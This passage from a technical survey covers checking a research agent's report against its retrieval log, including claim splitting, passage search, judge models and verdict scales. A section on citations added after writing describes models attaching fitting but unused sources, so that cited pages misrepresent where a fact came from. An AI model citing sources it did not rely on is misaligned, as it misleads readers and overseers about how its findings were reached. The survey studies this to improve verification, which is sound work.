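Models have wrongly passed claims that combine several parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a three-part claim in which one part gave the wrong direction of nerve cell degeneration. When a model judges such a claim as a whole, evidence for the other parts can outweigh the error. Splitting the claim led to the right verdict. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also found that a model approved statements with several parts on partial evidence.

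Missed claims can move the score in either direction. The original Easton Quay report has five claims, and the log supports three of them, or 60%. If the extractor misses the Sandford claim, the score rises to 75%. If it misses the start date, the score falls to 50%. Duplicates can also change the score, as *MedScore* (2025) notes for medical answers. Listing the start date twice would give four supported claims out of six, or 67%. The extractor should therefore remove repeated claims but record every place they appear.

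### When to leave a sentence whole

Splitting does not always improve verdicts. In tests for *MiniCheck* (2024), it hardly changed GPT-4's performance but multiplied the cost by about two to four, because each claim typically contained that many atomic facts. Liu and colleagues found that their largest judge model scored an F1 of 86.2% on short claims when it read each one whole, and 81.1% to 85.9% with the three splitting methods. With splitting, one wrongly rejected part was enough to fail a whole claim. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that turning numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions about side issues drew the model's reasoning away from the main point.

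*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) keeps each report sentence intact and gives the judge the full report as context. If any part of the sentence is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. This avoids errors in extracting claims, but the label alone doesn't show which part to correct.

Most of these experiments gave the judge a claim and its evidence and asked for one verdict. A log check has to find the evidence first, and the evidence for different parts of a sentence is often on different pages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not measure any benefit from more targeted searches.

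Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the evidence for each part. Splitting clearly improved the verdicts when the model received each part with its own evidence. When the model received the same block of evidence with every part, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. Wrong verdicts on individual parts did more damage than leaving doubtful parts undecided.

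Splitting a report's longer sentences makes sense, provided the checker then searches for each claim separately. Short sentences that make only one claim can stay as they are. Storing the original sentence with every claim lets the judge look up any condition the extractor dropped.

### Uncited sentences, opinions, tables and calculations

Han and colleagues sort claims into six types. The first has a citation in the same sentence. The second and third rely on a citation given earlier, either in the same section or in a previous one. The other three are recaps, statements that need no citation, and specific statements with no identifiable source. DEER checks only the first three types against web pages, so it would not check the traffic and Sandford claims, although they would lower the report's score for evidence coverage. A checker with a log can search every retrieved page for these claims,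 and it should, because the report gives readers no page to consult.

The types are not reliable enough to decide which claims to skip, since the models' classifications had F1 scores of only 65% to 69%. The prompt may be part of the problem, because it lists an author's own findings among the statements that need no citation and then excludes findings from that group. It is safer to check every specific factual statement, cited or not.

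DeepHalluBench's prompt excludes sentences with hedges such as "may", "likely" and "seems", as well as judgements such as "effective". This keeps the list of claims objective, but it would leave "Traffic probably fell by 6%" unchecked because of one word. It would be better to keep "probably" in the claim and check whether the log supports the statement at that level of confidence.

An opinion that the report attributes to someone is a factual claim about that person. The log can show whether a newspaper called the bus scheme a triumph. If the agent calls it a triumph in its own voice, the extractor should mark the sentence as opinion and extract any factual claims it contains. The wording can make it unclear whose opinion a sentence expresses. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence in which John emphasised the support he had received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship".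 The remark about mentorship could be John's or the writer's.

A forecast such as "The council expects the scheme to cost £2.5 million next year" is a claim about what the council expects, and a council document can support it. If the agent makes the forecast itself, the log can support only the facts and assumptions behind it. The claim should keep any condition on the forecast, such as "if the operator's price stays the same".

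A table cell means little by itself. To turn "1.31" into a claim such as "Buses in Easton Quay carried 1.31 million passengers in the first year of free travel", the extractor has to combine it with its row, column, unit and caption. It should also attach any citation in the caption or in another column. List items can be unclear by themselves too. Metropolitansky and Larson mention the item "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or something a company has done. The line introducing the list would probably show which, but in a long list it may fall outside the few sentences the extractor receives as context.

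Some figures, like the 24% rise in passengers, are the agent's own calculations and don't appear on any page. The extractor should mark them as calculations and record the inputs if the report gives them. Otherwise the checker has to find the inputs in the log and repeat the calculation.

If the inputs match the log but the result doesn't follow from them, the agent made an arithmetic mistake. If the inputs are missing from the log, the calculation is unsupported even if the arithmetic is right.

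### Every factual statement or only the conclusions

The two reports that Han and colleagues annotated averaged 364 claims each. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) extracts only conclusions, meaning statements where the report takes a position or presents a main finding, and usually finds six or seven per report. Huang and colleagues sampled 40 claims from each report for their human annotators, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong.

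Checking every claim catches small errors, such as a wrong cost that a reader might copy. But a score that counts every claim equally is a poor measure of whether the main answer is right. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compared normal answers with versions in which key information was wrong or missing. On open-ended questions, the overall scores differed by less than 5%.

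Conclusions matter more, but they are harder to turn into claims. Suppose the agent had concluded, from the passenger figures and the newspaper snippet about busier cafés, that free buses had revived Easton Quay's town centre. If the extractor split this into those two facts, both claims would be supported, but the word "revived" would go unchecked. If the extractor left the conclusion whole, the judge might fail it because no page states it, even if someone who read all the evidence would find it fair.

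Singha Roy and colleagues discuss a report that called one way of generating images "more promising" than another. Some of the cited papers supported this, but those papers and others had results showing that it held only under certain conditions. Their extractor therefore keeps the direction, confidence, scope and qualifications of each conclusion. Later steps gather evidence for and against the conclusion from all the cited documents and score how far it goes beyond that evidence. Huang and colleagues point out that conclusions like these often have no citation of their own, so a check limited to cited statements will miss them.

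For a log check, the extractor can list every factual statement, mark the conclusions and record which facts each conclusion relies on. If there isn't time to check everything, the checker can start with the conclusions and those facts. In this example, it would check the passenger figures and the café report before the cost, because the claim about the town centre depends on them.

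## Finding the passages that bear on each claim

The evidence for a claim may be two sentences in hundreds of pages. The checker has to find those sentences before the judge model can decide whether they support the claim. If the search misses them, the claim fails the check even though the agent read the evidence.

### Why the judge does not get the whole log

Giving the judge a few passages for each claim requires far less reading than giving it the entire log every time, which would be the simplest method. ZenML's *Building a Multi Agent Research System for Complex Information Tasks*, a summary of how Anthropic's research system works, mentions conversations of more than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The 20 runs that Zhan and colleagues audited contained about 286 claims each. With a log of 200,000 tokens and 286 claims, the judge would read about 57 million tokens if it received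 the whole log with every claim, but about 715,000 if it received five passages of 500 tokens per claim.

Zhan and colleagues also consider full-text checking sensitive to noise, meaning that irrelevant text can lead the judge to the wrong verdict. But selecting passages can lower accuracy too, as Han and colleagues found when they tested DEER's checker on claims that people had already judged. With whole cited pages and 20 claims per request, the checker scored an F1 of 91.6% and cost $3.46 per 1,000 claims. With only the two best passages, the cost fell to $0.95 but F1 fell to 87.3%. These figures don't fit the claim, in an appendix to the paper, that selecting passages keeps accuracy the same or improves it.

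The sample contained 82 supported claims and only five unsupported ones, so most of the checker's errors with selected passages must have been false alarms. Some of these probably occurred because the two passages did not include the supporting text. A sensible compromise is to search for passages first and give the judge the whole page only when a claim fails the first check.

### Cutting, comparing and ranking

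In DeepHalluBench, Zhan and colleagues use a typical search. A program cuts each page into passages of 15 sentences. An embedding model then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same model turns the claim into a vector. The usual measure of similarity between a claim's vector **c** and a passage's vector **p** is the cosine of the angle between them:

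$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{p}) = \dfrac{\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{p}}{\lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert}$

The program discards every passage with a similarity below 0.4. A second model, the reranker, takes the claim together with each remaining passage, one at a time, and scores the passage's relevance. This is slower than comparing vectors, which the program needs to compute only once per passage, but usually more accurate. The judge receives the five highest-scoring passages.

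The table shows how this might work for the claim that Easton Quay's free bus scheme cost the council £2.1 million in 2023–24. The similarity scores are invented.

| Passage in the log | Similarity | Above 0.4? | Rank after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's evaluation, on passenger numbers in the scheme's first year | 0.74 | Yes | 2 |
| Operator's annual report, including "The council paid £2.1 million for the scheme" | 0.68 | Yes | 1 |
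| Newspaper snippet, "Cafés report busier Saturdays" | 0.31 | No | – |

The council's evaluation has the highest similarity because most of its passage is about the scheme. The operator's report covers many other subjects, and only one sentence in its passage bears on the claim. The reranker can put that passage first because it compares the sentence directly with the claim.

### Choosing the settings

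Zhan and colleagues chose the threshold by testing their checker on FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. They changed only the threshold and measured how often the verdict was right.

| Similarity threshold | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on FEVER | 94.3% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 86.4% | 80.3% |

A threshold that is too high does far more damage than one that is too low. At 0.3, some weaker passages get through, but the reranker can still rank the best ones first. At 0.7, the program probably discards many passages that contain the evidence, and no later step can recover them. The 0.4 threshold is also specific to one embedding model, BGE-M3. Other models spread their scores differently, so anyone who changes the model should repeat the test.

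Zhan and colleagues tested every passage length from 1 to 20 sentences on part of FEVER. Passages of fewer than five sentences did worse, apparently because they cut statements off from their context. Results levelled out above 13 sentences and peaked at 15, with 94.33% accuracy. Longer passages did slightly worse and took more computation. The researchers did not run a similar test for the number of passages, but used five, following common practice.

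These settings may not suit a research agent's log. Zhan and colleagues point out that the FEVER checker had to find evidence in all of Wikipedia, whereas an agent typically retrieves hundreds of documents. The larger collection makes FEVER harder in one way, but nearly all of Wikipedia is unrelated to any given claim, while most pages in a log are about the same subject. A log on free buses may contain 40 passages about passenger numbers in different towns and years, all very similar to the claim. Retrieved pages also contain menus, tables and text from badly converted PDFs, which a program can't easily split into sentences.

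The accuracy figures can also hide failed searches. Zhan and colleagues put claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it does not settle into one "unsupported" category, so the verdict on such a claim is right even if the search finds nothing. Recall is more useful for a log check. Among claims that have evidence in the log, it is the share for which the search finds that evidence. Zhan and colleagues could not measure recall on real agent runs because nobody had marked the right passages in them.

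### Searching by name and in time order

Embeddings are good at matching different wordings of the same idea, but they can miss differences in names and numbers. Passages about free buses in two towns may get almost the same score, even though only one is about Easton Quay. Word matching is better at telling such passages apart.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAREV*, use word matching to evaluate agents that carry out tasks on websites while the user keeps changing the request. Suppose the user decides halfway through that every hotel must offer free breakfast. The evaluator writes a separate claim for each hotel in the agent's answer and identifies the claim's subject, in this case the hotel. It then looks for evidence in the following order:

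1. The evaluator checks the last page the agent had open. If that page settles the claim, the search ends.
2. Otherwise, the search starts at the point where the user asked for free breakfast and picks out later pages whose words match the hotel's name.
3. A model reads these pages in the order in which the agent saw them. The first page with enough evidence settles the claim.
4. If no page has enough evidence, the claim counts as unverified.

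A matching name only makes a page a candidate. The model still has to find the breakfast on it.

This method needs no embeddings and rarely confuses one hotel with another, but it would need some changes for a research report. Starting from the last page makes sense when an agent is booking a hotel, because the task usually ends on the page that matters, but the last page a research agent opens has no special importance. "Easton Quay" would appear on almost every page of the bus log, so the search would need a rarer word, such as the name of the bus operator. The search would also miss a page that calls the council "the local authority" and never names the town.

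Stopping at the first sufficient page could hide a conflict. If the agent had read the operator's report and later the council's final accounts, the search would find the £2.1 million figure and miss the £2.6 million one. A report checker should keep looking after it has found support. The order in which the agent fetched pages is still worth recording, because a page fetched after the agent first wrote down a figure can't be its source.

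Zhang and colleagues had people check whether the user's changes reached the agent at the right moment, but they report no such test of the evidence search. Han and colleagues provide a small comparison of word matching and embeddings. For word matching they used BM25, a formula that gives a passage credit for containing the claim's words, with more credit for rare words. With 20 claims per request and the model's reasoning effort set to low, accuracy was as follows:

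| Passages given to the judge | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| Four | 81.6% | 79.3% |

The test had only 87 claims, so the gaps between the two methods amount to two or three claims. Doubling the number of passages helped both methods but raised the cost by about 27% for BM25 and 35% for embeddings. Since the methods tend to miss different passages, a checker can run both and rerank the combined results.

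### Evidence in several passages

Some claims are supported only by two or more passages taken together. Suppose the report on Easton Quay had added that each extra passenger cost the council about £8.40. The operator's report gives the cost, £2.1 million, and the council's evaluation gives the increase in passengers, from 1.06 million to 1.31 million. Dividing £2.1 million by the 250,000 extra passengers gives £8.40, but neither page contains that figure, and neither passage looks much like the claim.

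DeepHalluBench's judge reads one passage at a time, so it would probably fail this claim. It could also fail a claim whose evidence is all on one page, if the two halves of that evidence are 20 sentences apart. Han and colleagues instead join the selected passages in document order, and their judge reads them together.

To check a calculation, the checker should search separately for each input and then give the judge all the passages at once. Here the judge might also notice that the cost is for 2023–24, probably a financial year, while the passenger figures start on 1 March. The £8.40 is therefore only approximate, which the judge couldn't tell from either passage alone.

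The program can also split a piece of evidence across two passages. "Free travel began on 1 March 2023" might be the last sentence of one passage, and "Passenger numbers rose by a quarter over the following year" the first sentence of the next. If neighbouring passages overlap by a few sentences, at least one of them will contain both sentences.

Repeated text can also crowd out other sources. If six newspapers printed the council's press release, their nearly identical passages could take all five places and leave no room for the operator's report. The program can avoid this by keeping only one passage from each group of near-copies.

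Claims such as "Easton Quay is the only town in the county with free buses" are the hardest to find evidence for. Unless a page states this directly, the evidence has to cover every other town in the county, and five passages are unlikely to be enough. The checker should mark such a claim for a wider search rather than assume the first five passages are all the evidence.

### Figures in tables

Tables fit badly into a search built on sentences. A table has few full stops, so a program may treat all of it as one enormous sentence or cut it in the middle and separate the numbers from their headings. Suppose the operator's annual report had given the council's payment only in a table:

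| Income (£000) | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fares, Easton Quay | 1,480 | 0 |
| Council payment, Easton Quay | 350 | 2,100 |

A passage taken from a table may contain only "350 2,100", which has almost nothing in common with the claim that the scheme cost £2.1 million. The program should therefore turn each cell into a full statement before the search, as with tables in the report. An example is "Council payment, Easton Quay, 2023–24: £2,100 thousand". It should also add the table's title, which may be the only place the company's name appears.

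The checker can then search for the number in several forms, including "2.1 million", "2.1m", "2,100,000" and "2,100" under a heading in thousands. A match identifies a candidate passage but is weak evidence for the claim, as the misattributed figures in *Beyond fabrication* showed. The judge still needs the row and column to see what the number measures. A text search will miss figures in a chart that the agent received as an image if the log stores only the page's text.

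### Sentences without a citation

Reports often cite a page once, then add several uncited sentences about the same finding. A checker that searches only cited pages has to work out which citation covers each of these sentences.

DEER does this by tracing how sentences depend on one another. In an example from Han and colleagues, a report cites source [1] for the statement that multi-junction solar cells exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence has no citation and attributes "this improvement" to layers of different semiconductor materials. Because "this improvement" refers to the previous sentence, the uncited sentence inherits source [1]. A third sentence says that the panels can withstand Category 4 hurricanes, and the method can't recover a source for it.

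When DEER's language model extracts a claim, it also records the position of the earlier sentence that the claim depends on. If C(s) is the set of citations in sentence s, and R(sᵢ) is the set of earlier sentences that sᵢ depends on, the checker uses the citations

$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \displaystyle\bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$

A sentence keeps its own citation and adds any that it inherits. The formula goes back only one step, so a sentence inherits nothing from an uncited sentence, even if that sentence depends on a cited one. The model therefore has to point directly to the sentence with the citation.

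Han and colleagues tested this on 131 uncited claims and compared it with a simpler rule that collects every citation within a window of nearby sentences.

| Method | Inherited citations that were right | Right citations found |
|---|---|---|
| DEER's tracing | 71% | 74% |
| Window of 5 | 68% | 80% |
| Window of 10 | 62% | 88% |
| Window of 15 | 56% | 93% |

Han and colleagues prefer tracing because it brings in fewer irrelevant citations. A checker trying to avoid false alarms might still reasonably choose a window of ten, since a missing page can make a sound claim fail, while an extra page mainly costs money. The real error rate is likely to be higher than the one in the table, because the test included only claims that the model had correctly identified as depending on an earlier citation, and the model often got the type of claim wrong.

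Even when the model finds the right earlier sentence, that sentence's source may be unrelated to the new claim. In "Car traffic in the town centre fell by 6% in the scheme's first year", "the scheme" is clear only from earlier sentences, so DEER's model might give the claim their citation to the council's evaluation. But the agent never cited that page for traffic, and the page doesn't cover it. The claim would appear to have a bad citation when the report gives no source for it.

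Searching the whole log avoids this guesswork, but inherited citations are still useful for checking whether a reader who goes back to the nearest relevant source would find the claim there. The checker should label them as inherited so that nobody mistakes them for citations the agent wrote.

### Citations added after writing

An agent can cite pages as it writes or look for sources after finishing the text. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that citing during writing takes only one pass but depends on the model following citation instructions. Some methods that look for sources afterwards trace a sentence back using signals inside the model, such as attention patterns, that ordinary logs don't include.

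In 2025, Anthropic described a system with a separate citation step. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* shows a citation agent in addition to the lead agent and the sub-agents that search. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi Agent Research Systems with Claude*, once the research is finished, the citation agent goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong.

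Citing afterwards has one main advantage, which is that more statements get a source. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods of each kind, nearly all using the same small Llama model. On ALCE, a set of open questions, the most advanced method that cited afterwards included 75% of the expected citations, against 37% for the equivalent method that cited while writing. On FEVER, citing while writing scored higher for correctness, at 94% against 75%, but covered only 27% of the expected citations, against 74%. The FEVER figures are hard to reconcile, because the paper defines coverage almost exactly as it defines recall, which is half of the correctness score.

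Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written for most high-stakes uses. They measure whether the citations match the expected ones and whether the evidence supports the text, but not whether the model used the pages it cited.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the page. They call it post-rationalization when a model already has an answer and attaches a page that seems to fit. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

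Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). One question was who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

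Planted words moved the citation for between 9% and 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained further with rewards for correct answers did about as badly as the model they started from. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. But their experiment measures how easily a few matching words can move a citation, and it used small models with five fixed passages. These models cited their sources while writing, so citing during writing doesn't guarantee faithful citations either.

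A citation agent can make a fact from the writing model's training look like a research finding in a log check. Suppose the model wrote from its training that Easton Quay's free buses began in March 2023, and a citation agent then found the date in the council's evaluation and cited it. A reader who follows the citation will find the claim confirmed. But someone using the log to assess the research agent would wrongly conclude that it took the date from the page, when the date came from training, which could supply a wrong date next time.

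The checker's own search can create the same impression, because it too looks for any page that fits the claim. A match shows that the agent received supporting text, but not that the agent used it. If the log includes the draft from before the citation step and the time of each fetch, the checker can use the order of events to rule out some pages. In a system with sub-agents, the log can also show that a page reached only a sub-agent, whose summary left out the fact. In other cases, the checker may not be able to tell from the log whether the model read a fact or remembered it.

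The check is even weaker if the citation agent and the checker use the same models. If the citation agent cited a passage about free buses in another town because it was similar to the claim, the checker may accept it for the same reason. The checker is less likely to repeat the mistake if it uses a different embedding model and a different judge, and also runs a word search for the town's name.

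## Deciding whether a passage supports a claim

After the checker finds passages for a claim, a judge model reads them and gives a verdict. The verdict depends on the labels the judge can choose from, the kind of model it is, and how it is instructed to handle doubtful cases.

### What the verdict scales hide

The simplest scale has two labels, supported and unsupported. Zhan and colleagues use it in DeepHalluBench and cite earlier research that found the line between refuted and unsettled claims to be highly subjective.

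Other benchmarks use three labels. DeepResearch-ReportEval, introduced in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), uses full, partial and no support. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses supported, contradicted and insufficient.

The table applies all three scales to the council's evaluation of the free buses in Easton Quay. The evaluation gives a start date of 1 March 2023 and a rise in passengers from 1.06 million to 1.31 million.

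| Claim | Two labels | Full, partial or none | Supported, contradicted or insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free travel began in March 2023, and a single fare had cost £2 before that | Unsupported | Partial | Insufficient |
| Free travel began in March 2023, and buses carried 1.5 million passengers in the first year | Unsupported | Partial | Contradicted |
| Passenger numbers fell in the first year | Unsupported | None | Contradicted |
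| Car traffic in the town centre fell by 6% | Unsupported | None | Insufficient |
| Any claim, if the cited page returns an error | Unsupported | None | Insufficient |

Every row gets the same verdict on the two-label scale, although a wrong figure needs correcting and an unmentioned one needs a source. "Partial" does not distinguish the unmentioned fare from the wrong passenger figure. "Insufficient" is the broadest of the three-way labels because the judge is instructed to use it for weak support, missing evidence, unrelated pages and "page not found" messages. A nearly correct claim can therefore get the same label as one with a dead link.

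Averages hide even more. Fan and colleagues score full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. If f is the share of claims with full support, n the share with none and s the average score, then s = f − n. They publish s and f, so the other two shares follow:

$n = f - s, \qquad p = 1 - 2f + s$

| System | Average score | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
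| Qwen | 0.55 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 0.49 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 56% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's agent has a slightly higher average than Gemini, but it cited pages that didn't support its claims at all more than twice as often. The averages are also imprecise. On 120 reports scored by experts, the judge's average differed from the experts' by 0.29 per report, and Fan and colleagues had tuned the judge's instructions on those same reports. These errors partly cancel out over many reports, but they are large compared with the 0.13 gap between the best and worst systems.

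A more detailed scale can name the kind of error. *InFi-Check* (2026) trains a model to do this, using examples that a program created by adding nine kinds of error to supported claims. For a log check, four labels are probably enough: supported, partly supported, contradicted and not addressed. The checker should record missing page text separately, since it is a gap in the evidence. If the extractor has split the report well, "partly supported" should be rare, and the judge can note which part failed.

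### Entailment models and language-model judges

An entailment model reads a passage and a claim together and gives a probability to each possible relation between them, usually entailment, contradiction and neutral. It is fast and takes little computation, but it can't take new instructions, and it may rate a claim as supported just because the passage uses similar words. A language-model judge receives written rules and examples. In DeepHalluBench, the judge must reason step by step, then return a verdict, a one-sentence explanation and a confidence score. This takes much more computation, but the explanation helps a reviewer see why a claim failed.

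Zhan and colleagues combine a small entailment model with a large language model. The small model, a version of DeBERTa, checks the claim against the passage first. If it predicts entailment with a confidence above 0.99, the claim counts as supported and the check ends. Every other claim goes to the large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so only the large model can reject a claim.

They tested this arrangement on 659 claims from FEVER and 279 from SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims with research paper abstracts as evidence.

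| Judge | FEVER claims | Accuracy | SciFact-Open claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, confidence above 0.99 | 261 | 98.47% | 111 | 90.09% |
| Small model, 0.95 to 0.99 | 93 | 86.02% | 42 | 71.43% |
| Small model, 0.90 to 0.95 | 25 | 68.00% | 13 | 84.62% |
| Large model alone | 659 | 93.33% | 279 | 85.87% |
| Combination | 659 | 94.02% | 279 | 86.23% |

The combination's main benefit is lower cost, because the small model settled about 40% of the claims in each set and the large model had to judge only the rest. The gain in accuracy, four or five claims on FEVER and one on SciFact-Open, is too small to show that the combination is more accurate than the large model alone.

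The high threshold looks sensible, since accuracy on FEVER drops quickly below it. But the 68% comes from only 25 claims, and on SciFact-Open the lowest band did better than the one above it. The 98.47% may also overstate the small model's accuracy, because its training data included FEVER, as its full name indicates. On SciFact-Open, about one in ten of its most confident verdicts was wrong. If these were all entailment verdicts, as the rule implies, they were false passes that the large model would never check.

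### Lenient defaults

Zhan and colleagues tell the judge to count ambiguous cases as supported. They acknowledge that this may make their estimate of unsupported claims too low. Suppose that 20 of the 100 claims in a report have no support in the log, but the judge finds five of them ambiguous and counts them as supported. The measured rate is then 15% instead of 20%. An agent that writes vaguely may benefit more than one that gives exact figures, because it is harder to tell whether a passage supports a vague claim.

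A second lenient rule applies to intermediate claims, which the agent makes in its notes and summaries before the final report. If no retrieved page supports such a claim, the system finds the ten most similar claims it has already accepted. A language model then passes the new claim if it is a reasonable inference from those ten, a sensible next step or common knowledge. In one example from the model's prompt, an agent plans to review a poet's bibliography for clues. The agent later claims that this will help to identify the poet, and the claim passes although no page states it.

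This rule is reasonable because a researcher has to draw inferences, and treating each one as a fabrication would make the error rate meaningless. But the rule lowers the measured error rate, which covers intermediate claims as well as those in the report. If the judge wrongly accepts a claim, it may then use that claim to justify others. The common-knowledge exception also departs from the usual meaning of support, because a claim can pass without any evidence in the log. It would be clearer to label such claims "accepted as inference" or "accepted as common knowledge" and count them separately.

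Judging several passages one at a time makes the check more lenient, because a single "supported" verdict is enough to pass a claim. If a judge wrongly accepted 3% of passages that don't support the claim, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass about 14% of unsupported claims after reading five passages for each. The real figure would probably be lower, since a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar passages.

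A strict default has the opposite effect and produces more false alarms. A checker can avoid choosing a default by keeping "doubtful" as a verdict and reporting two error rates, one that counts doubtful claims as supported and one that counts them as unsupported.

### Small judges trained for the task

MiniCheck showed in 2024 that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at checking claims against documents. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared a version of MiniCheck with larger judges on claims about 100 people and other entities. Its accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o.

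Accuracy is lower on unfamiliar subjects. According to *FISCAL* (2025), the larger MiniCheck-7B correctly classified only 71.7% of a set of financial claims. Further training on artificial financial examples raised its accuracy to 86.7%. On FinDVer, a separate financial test set, the same training raised accuracy only from 69.2% to 75.6%.

Most of these judges compete on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have marked whether a document supports each claim. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a judge keeps and the share of unsupported claims that it catches:

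$\mathrm{BAcc} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{supported claims kept} + \text{unsupported claims caught}\right)$

Guessing gives about 50%. A judge that passes everything also gets 50%, even if nearly all the claims are supported.

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model with only one billion parameters to write a short explanation before its verdict. It scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, against 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B. This small lead is weak evidence, because ThinknCheck had trained on other examples from the same collection. On SciFact, which it had not trained on, it scored 64.7%, while MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. A version trained to answer without an explanation scored 21.7% on SciFact. This is so far below guessing that poor judgement may not be the only cause, and the format of its answers may perhaps have contributed.

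In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return an answer and its probability without writing any text. By November these held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, with scores between 78.5% and 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system that combines two decision models with a general-purpose language model and scored 79.51%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they ran the full test only once and published every prediction. The score's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so gaps of a point or less between judges mean little.

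The two halves of the score are more useful for choosing a judge. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson got these results:

| Judge | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Combined system | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

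The scores are within about two points of each other, but the two decision models miss about a third of the unsupported claims, while the general-purpose model misses about a fifth. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found a similar pattern on 495 claims from the same collection. The decision model Jev scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8%. Jev passed more of the unsupported claims (23.2%, compared with 14.1%), but it cost about five cents per 1,000 claims, while GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93.

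Do Rosario and Atef also tried accepting Jev's confident verdicts and sending the rest to the larger GPT-6 Astra. This scored 74.1% at about a third of GPT-6 Astra's cost, but it still passed 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Sending the same share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence did not noticeably help to choose which claims to send.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found confidence more useful. They used GPT-6 only for the 31% of cases in which Jev was least certain, and got 0.9 points more accuracy than with GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. But the judge had to choose the better of two answers rather than compare a claim with a passage. The test by Do Rosario and Atef is closer to a log check, though it may be too small to detect a modest benefit. Li and colleagues recommend setting the confidence threshold on about 100 labelled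 examples from the intended task, which would be sensible here too.

In a log check, the cheapest safe way to use a small judge is probably to have it pass obvious matches, such as a claim that repeats a sentence from the page. The claims behind the main conclusions should go to the stronger judge even if the small judge's confidence score is high.

### How often people and models agree

All these scores treat human labels as correct, but people also make mistakes and disagree with one another. The best evidence comes from the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly event where research groups test their systems on the same questions. The track tested systems that write answers from retrieved passages and cite them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of trained human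 judges with those of GPT-4o on the answers that 45 entries gave to 36 questions. Both rated each sentence as having full, partial or no support, and read only the first passage it cited.

On 22 of the questions, the human judges labeled 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and they agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of them. That is modest, because the label totals imply about 34% agreement by chance. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the human judges. Agreement rose to 72% on the other 14 questions, where the human judges saw GPT-4o's label first. Some of that increase is probably because the judges tended to accept the label they were shown.

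Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to judge 537 of the disputed pairs.

| Condition in which the dispute arose | Third judge agreed with GPT-4o | Third judge agreed with the first human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge worked alone | 51% | 31% |
| Human judge saw GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% |

This suggests that many of the disagreements were human mistakes, but it does not make GPT-4o a reliable standard, because the third judge disagreed with it on nearly half of these pairs. Another language model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o considerably more than the third judge did. But two models may share biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and an independent person.

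Human judges and GPT-4o made different kinds of mistakes. Human judges overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew. One judge marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gave both ages. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. It also marked sentences as partially supported when they shared only a theme with the passage.

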